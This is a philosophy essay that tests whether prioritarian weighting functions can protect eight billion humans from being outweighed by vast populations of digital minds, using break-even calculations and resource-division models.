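# Can prioritarian weights protect a few billion humans from being outweighed by trillions of digital minds?

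## The conflict and the prioritarian rule

Prioritarianism is the moral view that a benefit improves an outcome more the worse off its recipient is. Utilitarianism, its nearest rival, counts equal benefits equally, whoever receives them. Both views add up benefits and losses across everyone a choice affects, so both allow swamping, in which small gains to very many well-off individuals outweigh large losses to a smaller number who end up badly off. Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware, could be far more numerous than any human population.

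Suppose eight billion humans live at welfare level 50 and a much larger population of digital minds lives at level 100. These levels measure how well a life goes for the one living it, on a scale that humans and digital minds share. A policy such as diverting most of the world's energy to computing would lower every human to 10 and raise every digital mind to 100.1. Would that be a change for the better, and could it justify what happens to the humans? Each human loses 400 times as much as each digital mind gains, so by simple addition, the policy is better if there are more than 400 digital minds for every human, or 3.2 trillion in all.

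Someone can find that verdict appalling without thinking that humans count for more just because they are human. Prioritarianism seems like a natural view for such a person because it gives extra weight to the worse off. In this standard case, the humans end up far worse off than the digital minds, so they would get that extra weight, though it may not be enough to protect them.

### How digital minds could become so numerous

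*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), a draft paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives reasons to take a population of trillions of digital minds seriously. It starts from the premise that anyone with spare hardware can copy software exactly and quickly, so an additional digital mind needs only a machine to run on. Manufacturers can keep building machines for as long as the minds' work covers the cost. A human baby takes nine months to be born and many years to grow up, whereas a copied mind is mature from the start. Population growth that would take humans several centuries could therefore happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. Forty-two doublings turn one mind into more than four trillion, so the practical limit would be hardware and energy, not the speed of reproduction.

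Shulman and Bostrom also expect digital minds to need few resources. In their hypothetical example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could instead sustain ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to one. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, pointed out that they call low upkeep plausible but offer little argument for it and cite no source. The size of any future digital population is therefore conjecture, though the argument from copying is stronger than the argument from low upkeep. We can still ask the moral question despite considerable doubt about population size, because the standard case tests a principle whether or not anyone ever builds the machines.

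### One enormous claim or very many small ones

There are two quite different ways in which digital minds might outweigh humans, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The better-known case is the "utility monster", which Robert Nozick described in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains far more from any sacrifice we make than we lose by it, so total welfare is highest if the monster gets everything. Shulman and Bostrom think the name is potentially offensive and instead use "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might qualify by running thousands of times faster than a brain, and so having more subjective experience each year, or by feeling pleasures that no human can feel.

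The other way needs no extraordinary individual, only a very large population. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, doubted that anyone can picture Nozick's monster, because its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as the best life we know of for all the world's resources to do more good in its hands than among billions of starving people. He observed that a vast population is "another Utility Monster", and that we can imagine this one by thinking of an ordinary life and then of a great many of them. He still allowed that an impossible case might serve as a partial test of a moral principle. Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, goes further and argues that we cannot test a principle on a case we cannot imagine, so Nozick's monster is not a good objection and the large population is the one to worry about.

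In his own example, Parfit compared a smaller population with excellent lives to an enormous population of different people with lives barely worth living. In the standard case, by contrast, everyone exists either way, and the digital minds already live very well. The two examples share only the arithmetic by which tiny amounts for each individual add up to a large total.

Mathers mainly objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate individual super-beneficiaries with groups that benefit collectively. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but list reproductive capacity first among the routes to becoming one. Having a trillion copies does not make a mind any better at turning resources into welfare. Mathers adds that large numbers would only give digital minds more of the world's total welfare, and would not make them more efficient as a group than humans. He allows that the subsection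 may just be in the wrong place, which seems the likelier explanation, since the paper's abstract keeps collective benefits and individual super-beneficiaries apart. The distinction still matters, because the digital minds in the standard case might be quite poor at using resources and their 0.1 apiece would still add up to a large total.

### The prioritarian sum

To see what prioritarianism can do about this, we need the rule in its exact form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the usual one. Utilitarianism scores an outcome by adding up everyone's welfare levels, w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N. Prioritarianism first passes each level through a priority function g, and scores the outcome by

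g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N).

The function g must always rise with welfare, so that a gain to anyone makes the outcome better if nobody else is affected. It must also flatten as welfare increases, so that each further unit adds less moral value than the one before. Its concavity is how fast it flattens.

The square root is a simple example. Raising someone's welfare from 4 to 9 takes the root from 2 to 3, which adds 1 to the moral score. Raising someone's welfare from 100 to 121 takes the root from 10 to 11, which also adds 1. Five units of welfare for the worse-off person therefore count as much as twenty-one for the better-off person.

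The priority function applies once we know how much welfare each individual stands to gain. It is therefore different from the familiar point that money does less good for the rich, which is about how much welfare a resource produces and which utilitarians accept where the facts support it. Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* brought the view to the attention of most philosophers, claimed that "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance". He meant this as a moral claim that always holds, not as an empirical generalisation with exceptions.

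Any rising, flattening curve will do for g, which makes prioritarianism a family of rankings with a great deal of room inside it. Parfit's own lead example shows how much. It comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagined choosing between a move to the city, where his disabled second child could get treatment, and a move to the suburbs, where his healthy first child would flourish. In Parfit's figures the city leaves the healthy child at 20 and the other at 10, and the suburb leaves them at 25 and 9. Nagel's thought was that helping the worse-off child is more urgent, even though the healthy child stands to gain more. Here is how four choices of g score the two moves:

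| Priority function | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| g(w) = w (utilitarian) | 30 | 34 | Suburb |
| Square root of w | 7.63 | 8.00 | Suburb |
| Natural logarithm of w | 5.30 | 5.42 | Suburb |
| −1/w | −0.150 | −0.151 | City |

(The minus signs in the last row don't matter, because we only need to know which score is higher.) The square root and the logarithm are both prioritarian functions, but moving to the suburbs still scores higher under each. A prioritarian who wants to reach Nagel's answer with these figures needs a more concave function than either.

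Parfit did not specify how concave the function should be. He wrote that the view does not tell us how much priority the worse off should get, and that to decide how large a benefit to the better off would outweigh a loss to the worse off, "we must simply use our judgement". Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, adds that there may not always be a precise answer, though in many cases the answer would be clear. Relying on judgement is reasonable when the choice is between two children, but less comfortable when it is between eight billion humans and trillions of digital minds. Few of us have any practice judging cases of that size, and two functions that look equally sensible for a family could give opposite verdicts.

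The possible views range from utilitarianism, where g is a straight line and nobody gets priority, to leximin. Leximin prefers the outcome where the worst off fare better. If the worst off fare equally well in both outcomes, it compares the second worst off, and so on. Under leximin, no number of gains to the better off can make up for a loss to someone below them, so the humans in the standard case are safe from being outweighed.

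The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses two conditions to distinguish prioritarianism from utilitarianism and leximin. The first is that transferring a fixed amount of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, is an improvement. Prioritarianism and leximin meet this condition, while utilitarianism is indifferent to such transfers. The second is that when one outcome is better than another, a small enough change to everybody's welfare in it never reverses the ranking. Prioritarianism and utilitarianism meet this condition, but leximin does not, because the tiniest loss to the worst off can decide the ranking. As g becomes more concave, prioritarian verdicts approach those of leximin. But for any particular g, the weighted loss to a human who falls from 50 to 10 is finite and the weighted gain to each digital mind is more than zero, so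 there is always a break-even number of digital minds.

The weight on a benefit also depends only on the recipient's own level, never on how others are doing. Parfit compared this to the way people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Prioritarianism is therefore separable, meaning that the comparison of two outcomes does not depend on individuals whom the choice leaves unaffected. This is a disadvantage for the humans, because their claim grows stronger as they sink towards 10 but is not strengthened by trillions of others living at 100.

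The rule discounts Nozick's monster much more heavily than a large population. If a single being at level 100 gains a million units of welfare, its moral value under the square root rises from 10 to about 1,000, a gain of 990. If the same million units are spread over ten million beings at level 100, each gets 0.1 and its moral value rises by just under 0.005. Together these gains add almost 50,000, about fifty times the monster's gain. Each further unit adds less moral value as the monster's welfare rises, whereas each member of the population gains too little for this to have much effect. Concavity therefore protects against one enormous claim, but it can only reduce the weight of each small claim, and that weight doesn't fall further as the number of claims grows.

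The standard case also favors the humans by placing the digital minds at level 100. Prioritarians usually measure welfare over a whole life, and Shulman and Bostrom think that economic pressure could lead to obsolete minds being frequently deleted to make way for newer editions. There might then be immense numbers of psychologically mature digital minds that die almost immediately after they are created. If their lifetime welfare is below level 10, they get the extra weight, and prioritarianism makes matters worse for the humans.

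Someone can accept that an outcome is better and still think it wrong to bring it about, for instance because doing so means taking what belongs to other people. Shulman and Bostrom grant that many ethical theories contain such limits on how people may pursue better outcomes, but doubt that the limits keep humans safe. They argue that even if no rights are violated, digital minds might have a stronger claim than humans to state aid and natural resources, which would reduce what humans could defensibly keep.

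### Same minds, real welfare, one scale

The standard case takes three things for granted, and none of them is trivial.

I assume that the same minds exist whichever option is chosen, which makes this what Parfit called a Same People Choice. This sets aside the separate and much-disputed question of whether it is good to create new happy beings, and it fits a future in which the digital minds already exist. Shulman and Bostrom observe that in such a future, one can no longer exclude digital minds by saying that morality is concerned only with existing people, because they are existing people. On a simple utilitarian view, we ought then to give all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful.

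Digital minds have welfare, but it is unsettled whether any present AI system does. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin thought it unlikely that the systems of their day were conscious, but left room for doubt. They noted that philosophers also disagree about whether consciousness is sufficient or even necessary for welfare. The prioritarian literature is mostly about human persons, so applying its formula to software is an extension in any case.

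Finally, the conflict depends on all this welfare fitting on one scale. Shulman and Bostrom explain why that is hard if welfare consists of satisfied preferences. The usual method measures a preference's strength only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so comparing two agents requires a further assumption. One proposal is to give every agent equal say, but then a digital thermostat might count for as much as a person. Mathers suspects that the maximum intensity of pleasure is the same for every mind capable of it, which would rule out superhuman bliss but would not reduce the number of minds.

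Adding the same constant to everybody's level, or subtracting it, moves the zero of the scale. This never changes a utilitarian comparison between outcomes with the same members, but it can change a prioritarian one. If we subtract 8 from every figure in Nagel's example, the city gives 12 and 2 and the suburb gives 17 and 1. The utilitarian totals still differ by 4 in favour of the suburb, but the sum of the logarithms, which was higher for the suburb, is now higher for the city.

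## How many digital minds outweigh a large human loss

Given a priority function, we can calculate in a few lines of algebra how many digital minds are needed for the policy in the standard case to count as an improvement.

### The break-even number

Suppose H humans each fall by L units from level h, while D digital minds at level d each gain e. Anyone the policy leaves alone adds the same amount to the sum before and after, so those terms cancel. The policy therefore changes the prioritarian score by

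D[g(d + e) − g(d)] − H[g(h) − g(h − L)].

The first part is the weighted gain to the digital minds and the second is the weighted loss to the humans. The two are equal when D reaches the break-even number, D*:

D* = H[g(h) − g(h − L)] / [g(d + e) − g(d)].

The policy makes the outcome better if there are more than D* digital minds and worse if there are fewer. In the standard case, H is 8 billion, h is 50, L is 40, d is 100 and e is 0.1. Because D* is proportional to H, we can also express it as a number of digital minds per human.

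The formula proves that D* is finite for every priority function. The numerator is H times the difference between two real numbers, so it is finite, and the denominator is positive because g always increases. Any population of digital minds larger than D* outweighs the human loss. The proof doesn't depend on concavity, so D* remains finite however concave g is. It also remains finite if each mind gains only a millionth of a unit, or if g has an upper limit. Stroppa, in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, proposes such a limit for one individual's moral importance but sets none for the combined importance of many.

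Some prioritarians accept this openly. In *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, Holtug (2007) takes prioritarianism to imply that a large enough sum of benefits at any higher level can outweigh any finite sum of benefits at a lower one, so he doesn't count leximin as a version of it. He presents this as an assumption, but it follows from the additive formula if enough individuals share the benefits. One recipient may not be enough, since under some curves the moral value of a single individual's well-being levels off. However, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, call it questionable that trivial benefits to enough of the best off can outweigh a significant benefit to the worst-off person, and think one can argue that prioritarianism gives the worse off too little priority.

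For any priority function, some number of digital minds is large enough to outweigh the humans' loss. But for any particular number, say a quadrillion (10¹⁵), a prioritarian can find a function concave enough to protect the humans, as long as the digital minds live above the level to which the humans fall. To guarantee that protection, she has to know the size of the population before she chooses the function, and moral principles are normally supposed to come first. We don't expect the correct weight on a sick child's benefit, for example, to depend on how many servers somebody builds next year.

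Protecting the humans against any number of digital minds requires giving up one of the proof's premises. The first premise is that g always rises. If g were completely flat above level 60, the digital minds' gains would have no value, so no number of them could outweigh the humans' loss. But then raising every digital mind from 100 to 1,000 without making anyone worse off would not be an improvement, which is hard to believe.

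Another premise is that moral value is a single real number. A rule can instead give each outcome two scores and use the second only to break ties in the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a view of this kind, prioritarianism with a lexical threshold, on which no amount of benefit above the threshold can make up for any loss below it. If the threshold is 60, the humans' entire loss is below it and all of the digital minds' gains are above it. The entry's objection is that the view would protect someone just below the threshold from even a trivial loss, however large the losses to any number of people just above it. Leximin also avoids treating moral value as a single real number, but it doesn't need a threshold.

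Someone could drop the last premise, the separable sum, by making the weight on a benefit depend on the recipient's rank in the population.

No rule that gives priority to the worse off can keep all of these premises and avoid the problem. The encyclopedia entry reports a theorem about rankings that depend only on welfare, treat everybody impartially, and count a gain to anyone as an improvement when nobody loses. If such a ranking also favors transfers to the worse off, ignores unaffected individuals, and never reverses because of sufficiently small changes, it must be a prioritarian sum and therefore has a break-even number.

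Dropping a premise doesn't always prevent outweighing, either. The entry gives the example of a rule that compares outcomes by one prioritarian sum and breaks ties with a second, differently curved sum. That rule has no single real-valued score, but a large enough group of better-off individuals still outweighs the worse off.

### Break-even numbers for Atkinson functions

A finite number can still be enormous, so we need to know how large D* is for curves that people might actually use. The standard choice is the Atkinson family, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, gives the definition:

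g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or the natural logarithm of w when γ = 1.

The parameter γ sets the concavity. A small gain to someone at level w has weight w^(−γ), so at γ = 0 every gain has the same weight and we are back to utilitarianism. At γ = 2, a small gain at level 10 counts a hundred times as much as the same gain at level 100. The square root, the logarithm and −1/w, which disagreed about Nagel's two children, correspond to γ = 0.5, 1 and 2. (The formula for γ = 0.5 gives twice the square root, but the extra factor cancels out of D*.)

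For γ = 2, the curve is g(w) = −1/w. The moral value of each human's welfare falls from −1/50 to −1/10, or from −0.02 to −0.1, which is a loss of 0.08. Across eight billion humans, the loss is 640 million. The value for each digital mind rises from −1/100 to −1/100.1, a gain of 0.00000999. Dividing 640 million by 0.00000999 shows that about 64 trillion digital minds are needed to match the human loss. The same steps with other values of γ give the following results.

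| γ | Weight of a small gain at 10, relative to one at 100 | Break-even minds per human | Break-even number, D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 1 | 400 | 3.2 trillion |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 782 | 6.3 trillion |
| 1 | 10 | 1,610 | 13 trillion |
| 2 | 100 | 8,008 | 64 trillion |
| 3 | 1,000 | 48,072 | 385 trillion |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2.5 million | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 10 billion | 112 billion | 9 × 10²⁰ |

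The milder curves add little protection. The square root less than doubles the number of digital minds needed, and the logarithm quadruples it. For comparison, in Nagel's choice, on Parfit's figures for the two children, moving to the city scores higher than moving to the suburbs only if γ is above a threshold just under 1.9. A prioritarian who set γ at that threshold would think that about 52 trillion digital minds could outweigh the humans.

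How much protection the 52 trillion figure offers depends on how fast the digital population can grow. A population that starts with one mind exceeds the utilitarian figure after 42 doublings and the figure for γ = 2 after 46. If hardware and energy permitted, four more doublings would therefore cancel the extra protection that γ = 2 gives.

The larger values of γ look much more promising, but strong concavity mainly protects humans from ending up very badly off, and only incidentally from losing a lot. With γ = 2, a human who falls from 50 to 20 loses 0.03 of moral value, then loses another 0.05 by falling from 20 to 10, so the last ten units count for more than the first thirty. With γ = 5, the last ten units make up 94% of the whole loss.

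Suppose instead that the humans start at 100, like the digital minds, and fall to 60, so they still lose 40 units each. With γ = 5, the break-even number is now about 13 trillion, compared with 20,000 trillion when they fell from 50 to 10. With γ = 2, it is only 5.3 trillion. Prioritarian weights therefore do little to prevent a future in which humans lose two-fifths of their welfare but still live fairly well.

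### The zero of the scale

These figures also depend on which level of well-being counts as zero. Adler and Treich (2015) note in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* that anyone using an Atkinson function has to specify a ratio scale for well-being, which is a scale whose zero is not arbitrary, like that of length. On such a scale, it makes sense to call one life ten times as good as another.

The standard case shows why the zero point of the wellbeing scale must be specified. If we subtract 9 from every level, the humans fall from 41 to 1 and the digital minds live at 91. With γ = 2, the break-even number of digital minds then rises from 64 trillion to about 647 trillion, because the humans end up much closer to zero.

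For γ of 1 or more, g falls towards minus infinity as welfare approaches zero. A case where the humans fell to exactly zero wouldn't be a counterexample to the proof, because g has no real value there. Treating that value as minus infinity might seem to stop any number of digital minds from outweighing the humans, but this protection would be unattractive. One digital mind at zero would have the same infinite claim as all the humans, and the rule couldn't rank two outcomes that each had somebody at zero, because both would score minus infinity.

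The function −1/w also gives absurd results for lives below zero. It assigns a value of 0.1 to a life at level −10 but only −0.02 to a life at 50, so a person's fall from 50 to −10 would count as an improvement. Nebel points out similar absurdities for other values of γ. At γ = 3, for example, the function rises as welfare falls further below zero, so making miserable people even more miserable would improve the outcome.

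Nebel considers several ways to avoid negative levels and rejects them all. One is to use the function only when everybody is certain to have a life worth living, but we are never certain of that. Another is to set zero at the worst possible life, but there doesn't seem to be one, since any terrible life could contain more suffering. A third is to set zero separately for each choice, at the lowest level anyone reaches under any available option.

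His example against this last idea involves Ann and Bob, who are equally miserable. We can either benefit both by 1 unit or benefit Bob alone by 3. With the lowest available level set to zero, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and with γ = 0.5 it is better to benefit both. If we add a third option that makes both 100 units worse off, that option sets a new zero. The original options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and it is now better to benefit Bob alone. Adding the third option changes which of the other two is better, even though nobody would choose it.

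The standard case would have the same problem. The humans' level of 10 is the lowest in either option, so it would become zero, and any γ of 1 or more would give the humans infinite protection. Adding an even worse option that nobody wants would then remove that protection.

Nebel concludes that we must reject Atkinson functions. I think that's right if the function is meant to cover every possible life. The calculations above can still hold, since nobody in the standard case is near zero. But anyone who relies on a break-even number of 64 trillion rather than 647 trillion needs to explain where zero is.

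### Kolm–Pollak functions

The Kolm–Pollak family avoids this difficulty. We can write its priority function as g(w) = −e^(−βw), where β sets the concavity and e is now the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the gain to each mind. A small gain at level w then has a weight proportional to e^(−βw). Moving everyone up or down by the same amount multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels out of D*. Relative weights therefore depend only on how far apart two levels are, so it doesn't matter where we put zero or whether some levels are negative.

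For β = 0.05, each human's moral value falls by e^(−0.5) − e^(−2.5), or about 0.524, while each digital mind gains e^(−5) − e^(−5.005), or about 0.0000336. Dividing the human loss by the digital gain and multiplying by 8 billion gives a break-even number of about 125 trillion digital minds. Doubling β to 0.1 raises that number about fiftyfold, to 6,400 trillion.

The break-even number is almost twice as high for β = 0.05 as for γ = 2, although the two functions look about equally concave if we compare only gains at 10 and 100. A gain at 10 counts 90 times as much as a gain at 100 for β = 0.05, and 100 times as much for γ = 2. The break-even numbers differ because the humans fall from 50 to 10, and the two functions weight the levels in between differently. A gain at 20 counts 61% as much as a gain at 10 when β = 0.05, but only 25% as much when γ = 2. The Kolm–Pollak function therefore gives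 more weight to the earlier part of the fall.

It can also handle a policy that leaves the humans with lives worse than nothing. If they fell from 50 to −10, the break-even number for β = 0.05 would be about 370 trillion, three times as high as when they fall to 10. That increase seems reasonable, although one could want a much bigger one.

The drawback is that β depends on the unit of welfare. If we rescaled the welfare numbers by multiplying them all by ten, we would have to divide β by ten to keep the same ranking. Atkinson functions don't have this problem, because their rankings depend only on ratios between those numbers.

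Matthew Adler, who favours the Atkinson family, and other theorists have argued that a moral ranking can't depend on which scale we use, and have derived tight restrictions on the shape of g from this. Nebel thinks this rests on a mistake. He proposes applying the formula to quantities with units, such as 1 util or 2 utils, rather than to bare numbers, so that we can distinguish a real change in welfare from a change in how we record it.

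Read that way, β is 0.05 per unit of welfare, and changing the unit changes the number, just as a speed limit has different numbers in miles and kilometres. I find this persuasive as a reply about measurement, but it doesn't help us decide which β to use, and we would still need an independent way to tell how much welfare one unit is.

### Why the required concavity grows slowly

For Atkinson functions with γ above 1, a simple approximation shows what drives the break-even number. Write m for the level at which the humans end up, so that m = h − L. Each human then loses

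[m^(1−γ) − h^(1−γ)] / (γ − 1)

of moral value. If h is several times m and γ is well above 1, the second term is small compared with the first, and we can drop it. That is why it hardly matters where the humans started. On the other side, the gain e to each digital mind is tiny compared with its level, so its moral value rises by about e times the weight at d, which is e × d^(−γ). Dividing one by the other and multiplying by H gives

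D* ≈ Hm / ((γ − 1)e) × (d/m)^γ.

In the standard case, this gives 80 trillion for γ = 2, which is 25% too high because the starting level of 50 still has a small effect. For γ = 3, it gives 400 trillion instead of 385 trillion, and for γ = 5, it is accurate to within 1%.

The important part is (d/m)^γ. Here d/m is 10, so each extra unit of γ multiplies the break-even number by nearly ten (only "nearly", because γ − 1 is also growing underneath). We can turn the formula around to find how much concavity it takes to resist a given population D:

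γ ≈ [log(De/(Hm)) + log(γ − 1)] / log(d/m).

The required γ therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of minds, rising by only a little over three each time the digital population becomes a thousand times larger. Protecting the humans in the standard case requires a γ of about 3.5 against 10¹⁵ digital minds, about 6.9 against 10¹⁸, and just over 10 against 10²¹.

By the same formula, if each mind gains 0.01 rather than 0.1, it takes about ten times as many minds to outweigh the humans. For digital minds at level 100, the moral weight of their gains is very nearly proportional to the total welfare they gain, so spreading the same total across more of them does not protect the humans.

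This result is more favorable to prioritarianism than the proof might have suggested. Populations can grow exponentially, but the weights also grow exponentially with γ, so each doubling of the digital population raises the γ we need by only about a third of a unit. Setting γ = 5 would protect humans against about 18 quadrillion digital minds (54 doublings of a single mind), but not against 36 quadrillion (55 doublings). If there is a physical limit on how many minds can ever exist, we could in principle choose a γ high enough to protect humans against all of them.

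But the logarithm makes it easy to underestimate how much the weights change as γ rises. With γ = 3, a gain at 10 counts a thousand times as much as a gain at 100. With γ = 10, it counts ten billion times as much, and the same weights would apply when everyone involved is human. Even if such weights work, that doesn't settle whether anybody should accept them.

The welfare gap matters at least as much as the number of minds. The denominator of the formula for γ is log(d/m), so the required concavity falls as the gap widens. If the humans still end up at 10, γ = 1.5 is enough to keep 10¹⁵ digital minds living at 1,000 from outweighing the human loss. The required γ rises to 3.5 if the digital minds live at 100, 5.3 if they live at 50, and 13.9 if they live at 20. So the weights protect humans most easily from digital minds that are extremely well off, and much less from those whose lives are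 only somewhat better than the lives to which the humans would fall.

Kolm–Pollak functions follow a similar rule, but it uses the difference between the two levels instead of their ratio. The main term in the break-even number is e^(β(d − m)), where e is again the mathematical constant. If the difference is 90 units, β has to rise by slightly more than 0.026 for each tenfold increase in the population.

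### When the digital minds are not so well off

Most of the examples so far start the digital minds at 100, which makes it easier for priority for the worse off to protect humans. The next table keeps the humans' fall from 50 to 10 and the digital gain of 0.1, but varies the digital minds' starting level. The break-even numbers are in trillions.

| Level of the digital minds | γ = 0 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
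|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 64 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 16 | 630 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 0.0066 |

The utilitarian break-even number is the same wherever the digital minds start. With γ = 2, the number falls to 16 trillion when they start at the same level as the humans, and to 0.16 trillion, a twentieth of the utilitarian figure, when they start at 5. In the last case, the priority meant to protect humans works against them, and more concavity makes this worse. With γ = 5 and the same starting level of 5, the break-even number is 6.6 billion, fewer than the number of humans, because one mind's improvement from 5 to 5.1 would matter more than one human's fall from 50 to 10.

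Many people will find that last result absurd. It comes from choosing a very concave function to get the right answer for recipients at 100, then applying it to recipients at 5. A human who went from 5 to 5.1 would have the same claim, so the result doesn't depend on the recipients being digital minds.

The reversal occurs even when the digital minds are somewhat better off than the humans will be after their loss. At level 20, they are twice as well off, but with γ = 2 it takes only 2.6 trillion of them to outweigh the humans, which is below the utilitarian figure. This is because the humans lose most of their 40 units above level 20, where each unit counts for less. With γ = 2, the average weight across the fall equals the weight at about level 22.4, so concavity helps the humans if the digital minds live above that level and hurts them if they live below it. For γ = 5, the dividing line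 is at about 17.4. It keeps moving down towards 10 as γ increases, because the units lost near the end of the fall come to dominate the average.

Real populations would not all live at one level, and strong concavity protects humans less reliably when some digital minds are badly off. Suppose that 99% of the digital minds live at 100 and 1% live at 5, perhaps because someone keeps deleting them soon after creating them, as Shulman and Bostrom feared. Every mind gains 0.1. With γ = 2, the break-even number for the whole digital population drops from 64 trillion to 13 trillion. With γ = 5, it drops from 20,000 trillion to 0.66 trillion, which is lower than the utilitarian figure. Almost all of the weighted gain in the γ = 5 case comes from the 6.6 billion minds at level 5, which would be enough to outweigh the human loss without the other 99%.

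## Dividing a fixed stock of resources

In the standard case, each human's loss and each digital mind's gain are fixed in advance, so every extra digital mind strengthens the argument for the policy. Many real conflicts would instead be over a limited stock of energy, land or money, where more minds means less for each. How efficiently each mind turns resources into welfare then matters a great deal.

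### Moving one unit

Suppose a unit of resources gives a human one unit of welfare and gives a digital mind k units. Now take a small amount away from a human at level h and give it to a digital mind at level d. With an Atkinson function, each unit of welfare that the human loses has weight h^(−γ). The digital mind gains k times as much, but each unit of its gain has weight d^(−γ). The transfer is an improvement exactly when

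k > (d/h)^γ.

The number of minds does not matter here, because only two individuals are affected and, under separability, everyone else can be ignored. Spreading the same amount over a million digital minds at level d makes no difference either, because together they still gain k units for each unit the human loses. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) states the same rule in terms of the worse-off person's gain, with a one-unit gain to that person exactly offsetting a loss of (d/h)^γ to the better-off one.

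Nobody knows what k would be. Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical energy budget suggests a k of 120 if the lives are equally good, and intense pleasures or easily satisfied preferences could push it higher. With an illustrative k of 1,000, resisting the transfer requires a γ above about 10 when the digital mind is twice as well off as the human, above 3 when it is ten times as well off, and above 1.5 when it is a hundred times as well off. Moderate weights therefore protect a human who is already far worse off than the digital mind, but protecting one who is only somewhat worse off requires extreme weights.

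### The best division of the whole stock

Each transfer lowers h and raises d, so d/h grows until it reaches k^(1/γ), after which further transfers are no longer an improvement. With k = 1,000 and γ = 2, resources should keep moving to the digital minds until each is about 32 times as well off as each human.

*Optimal allocations to heterogeneous agents with an application to stimulus checks* (2022) proves that this method of giving each unit in turn to whoever makes best use of it leads to the best overall division, provided that the objective is an Atkinson function and successive units never do a recipient more good than earlier ones. The order in which recipients get units doesn't depend on the size of the stock, so a bigger stock only extends the same sequence.

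The human share follows directly. If each human gets x units of resources and each digital mind gets y, then h = x and d = ky. Setting ky/x equal to k^(1/γ) gives y = x × k^(1/γ − 1). With H humans and D digital minds, the humans' share of the whole stock is therefore

H / (H + D × k^(1/γ − 1)).

Now take 8 billion humans, 10 trillion digital minds and k = 1,000. Suppose the stock would put every human at welfare level 100 if the humans got all of it. If the digital minds got all of it instead, each would be at 80.

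| γ | Human share | Level of each human | Level of each digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00008% | 0.00008 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.08 | 80 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 78 |
| 5 | 17% | 17 | 67 |
| Leximin limit | 44% | 44 | 44 |

These results are much worse for the humans than the break-even numbers might suggest. In the standard case with γ = 2, it took 64 trillion digital minds to justify lowering the humans' welfare from 50 to 10. Here, with the same γ and only 10 trillion digital minds, the best division leaves the humans at 2.5. The exchange rate explains the difference. If 10 trillion digital minds each gain 0.1 in the standard case, they gain about three units of welfare for every unit the humans lose, compared with a thousand in the division problem.

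At γ = 1, k disappears from the formula and every mind gets the same amount of resources. Digital minds get more welfare from each unit, but this also makes them better off and so lowers the priority of benefiting them further. With a logarithmic function, these two effects cancel exactly.

An equal basic income would give every human and digital mind the same resources, which Shulman and Bostrom regard as a serious problem. They argue that if digital minds multiply quickly, an equal stipend would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Unequal stipends set by giving equal weight to equal benefits would be no better for humans, since the money would pay for a year of a digital mind's life rather than a day of a human's.

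The same paper on fairness and efficiency notes that engineers often use the logarithm (γ = 1) to allocate network bandwidth and time traffic signals, and that there are bargaining arguments that might seem to justify it. Those arguments are hard to apply to a division between humans and digital minds. They assume that we can rescale each person's welfare separately without changing the ranking of outcomes, which would make it meaningless to say that a digital mind gets a thousand times as much welfare from a unit of resources as a human does. They also start from what each side would have if bargaining failed, and there is no obvious fallback in this case.

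Above γ = 1, each human gets more resources than each digital mind, though still less welfare. Greater digital efficiency then helps the humans, because each digital mind needs fewer resources to reach a given level of welfare. If k were 120 instead of 1,000, the humans' share of resources would fall from 2.5% to 0.9% for γ = 2, and from 44% to 9% under leximin. Since a larger number of digital minds reduces the humans' share, this is a good reason to keep efficiency separate from numbers, as Mathers urged.

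Under a prioritarian function, humans here are like any other group that is badly off and also benefits less from help. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) applies the Atkinson formula to the choice of who gets a scarce benefit, such as a job interview or a university place. Raising γ increases the proportion of the disadvantaged group that is selected. But the proportion is lower when members of that group tend to gain less from being selected, because selecting them then sacrifices more total welfare.

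### What happens as digital minds multiply

For any fixed k and γ, the human share tends to zero as D grows, because the humans' term in the formula stays at H while the digital minds' term grows without limit. Leximin only changes how quickly this happens. Under leximin, the human share is H / (H + D/k), which in our example is 44% with 10 trillion digital minds, 0.8% with a quadrillion and 0.008% with a hundred quadrillion.

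When a fixed stock is divided, a prioritarian who knows the population can't always protect the humans by picking a function that is concave enough, as she could in the standard case. The human share rises with γ but never exceeds the share under leximin, which raises the worst off as high as the stock allows. If a quadrillion digital minds exist, leximin leaves everyone at 0.8, so no Atkinson function gives the humans even 1% of the stock.

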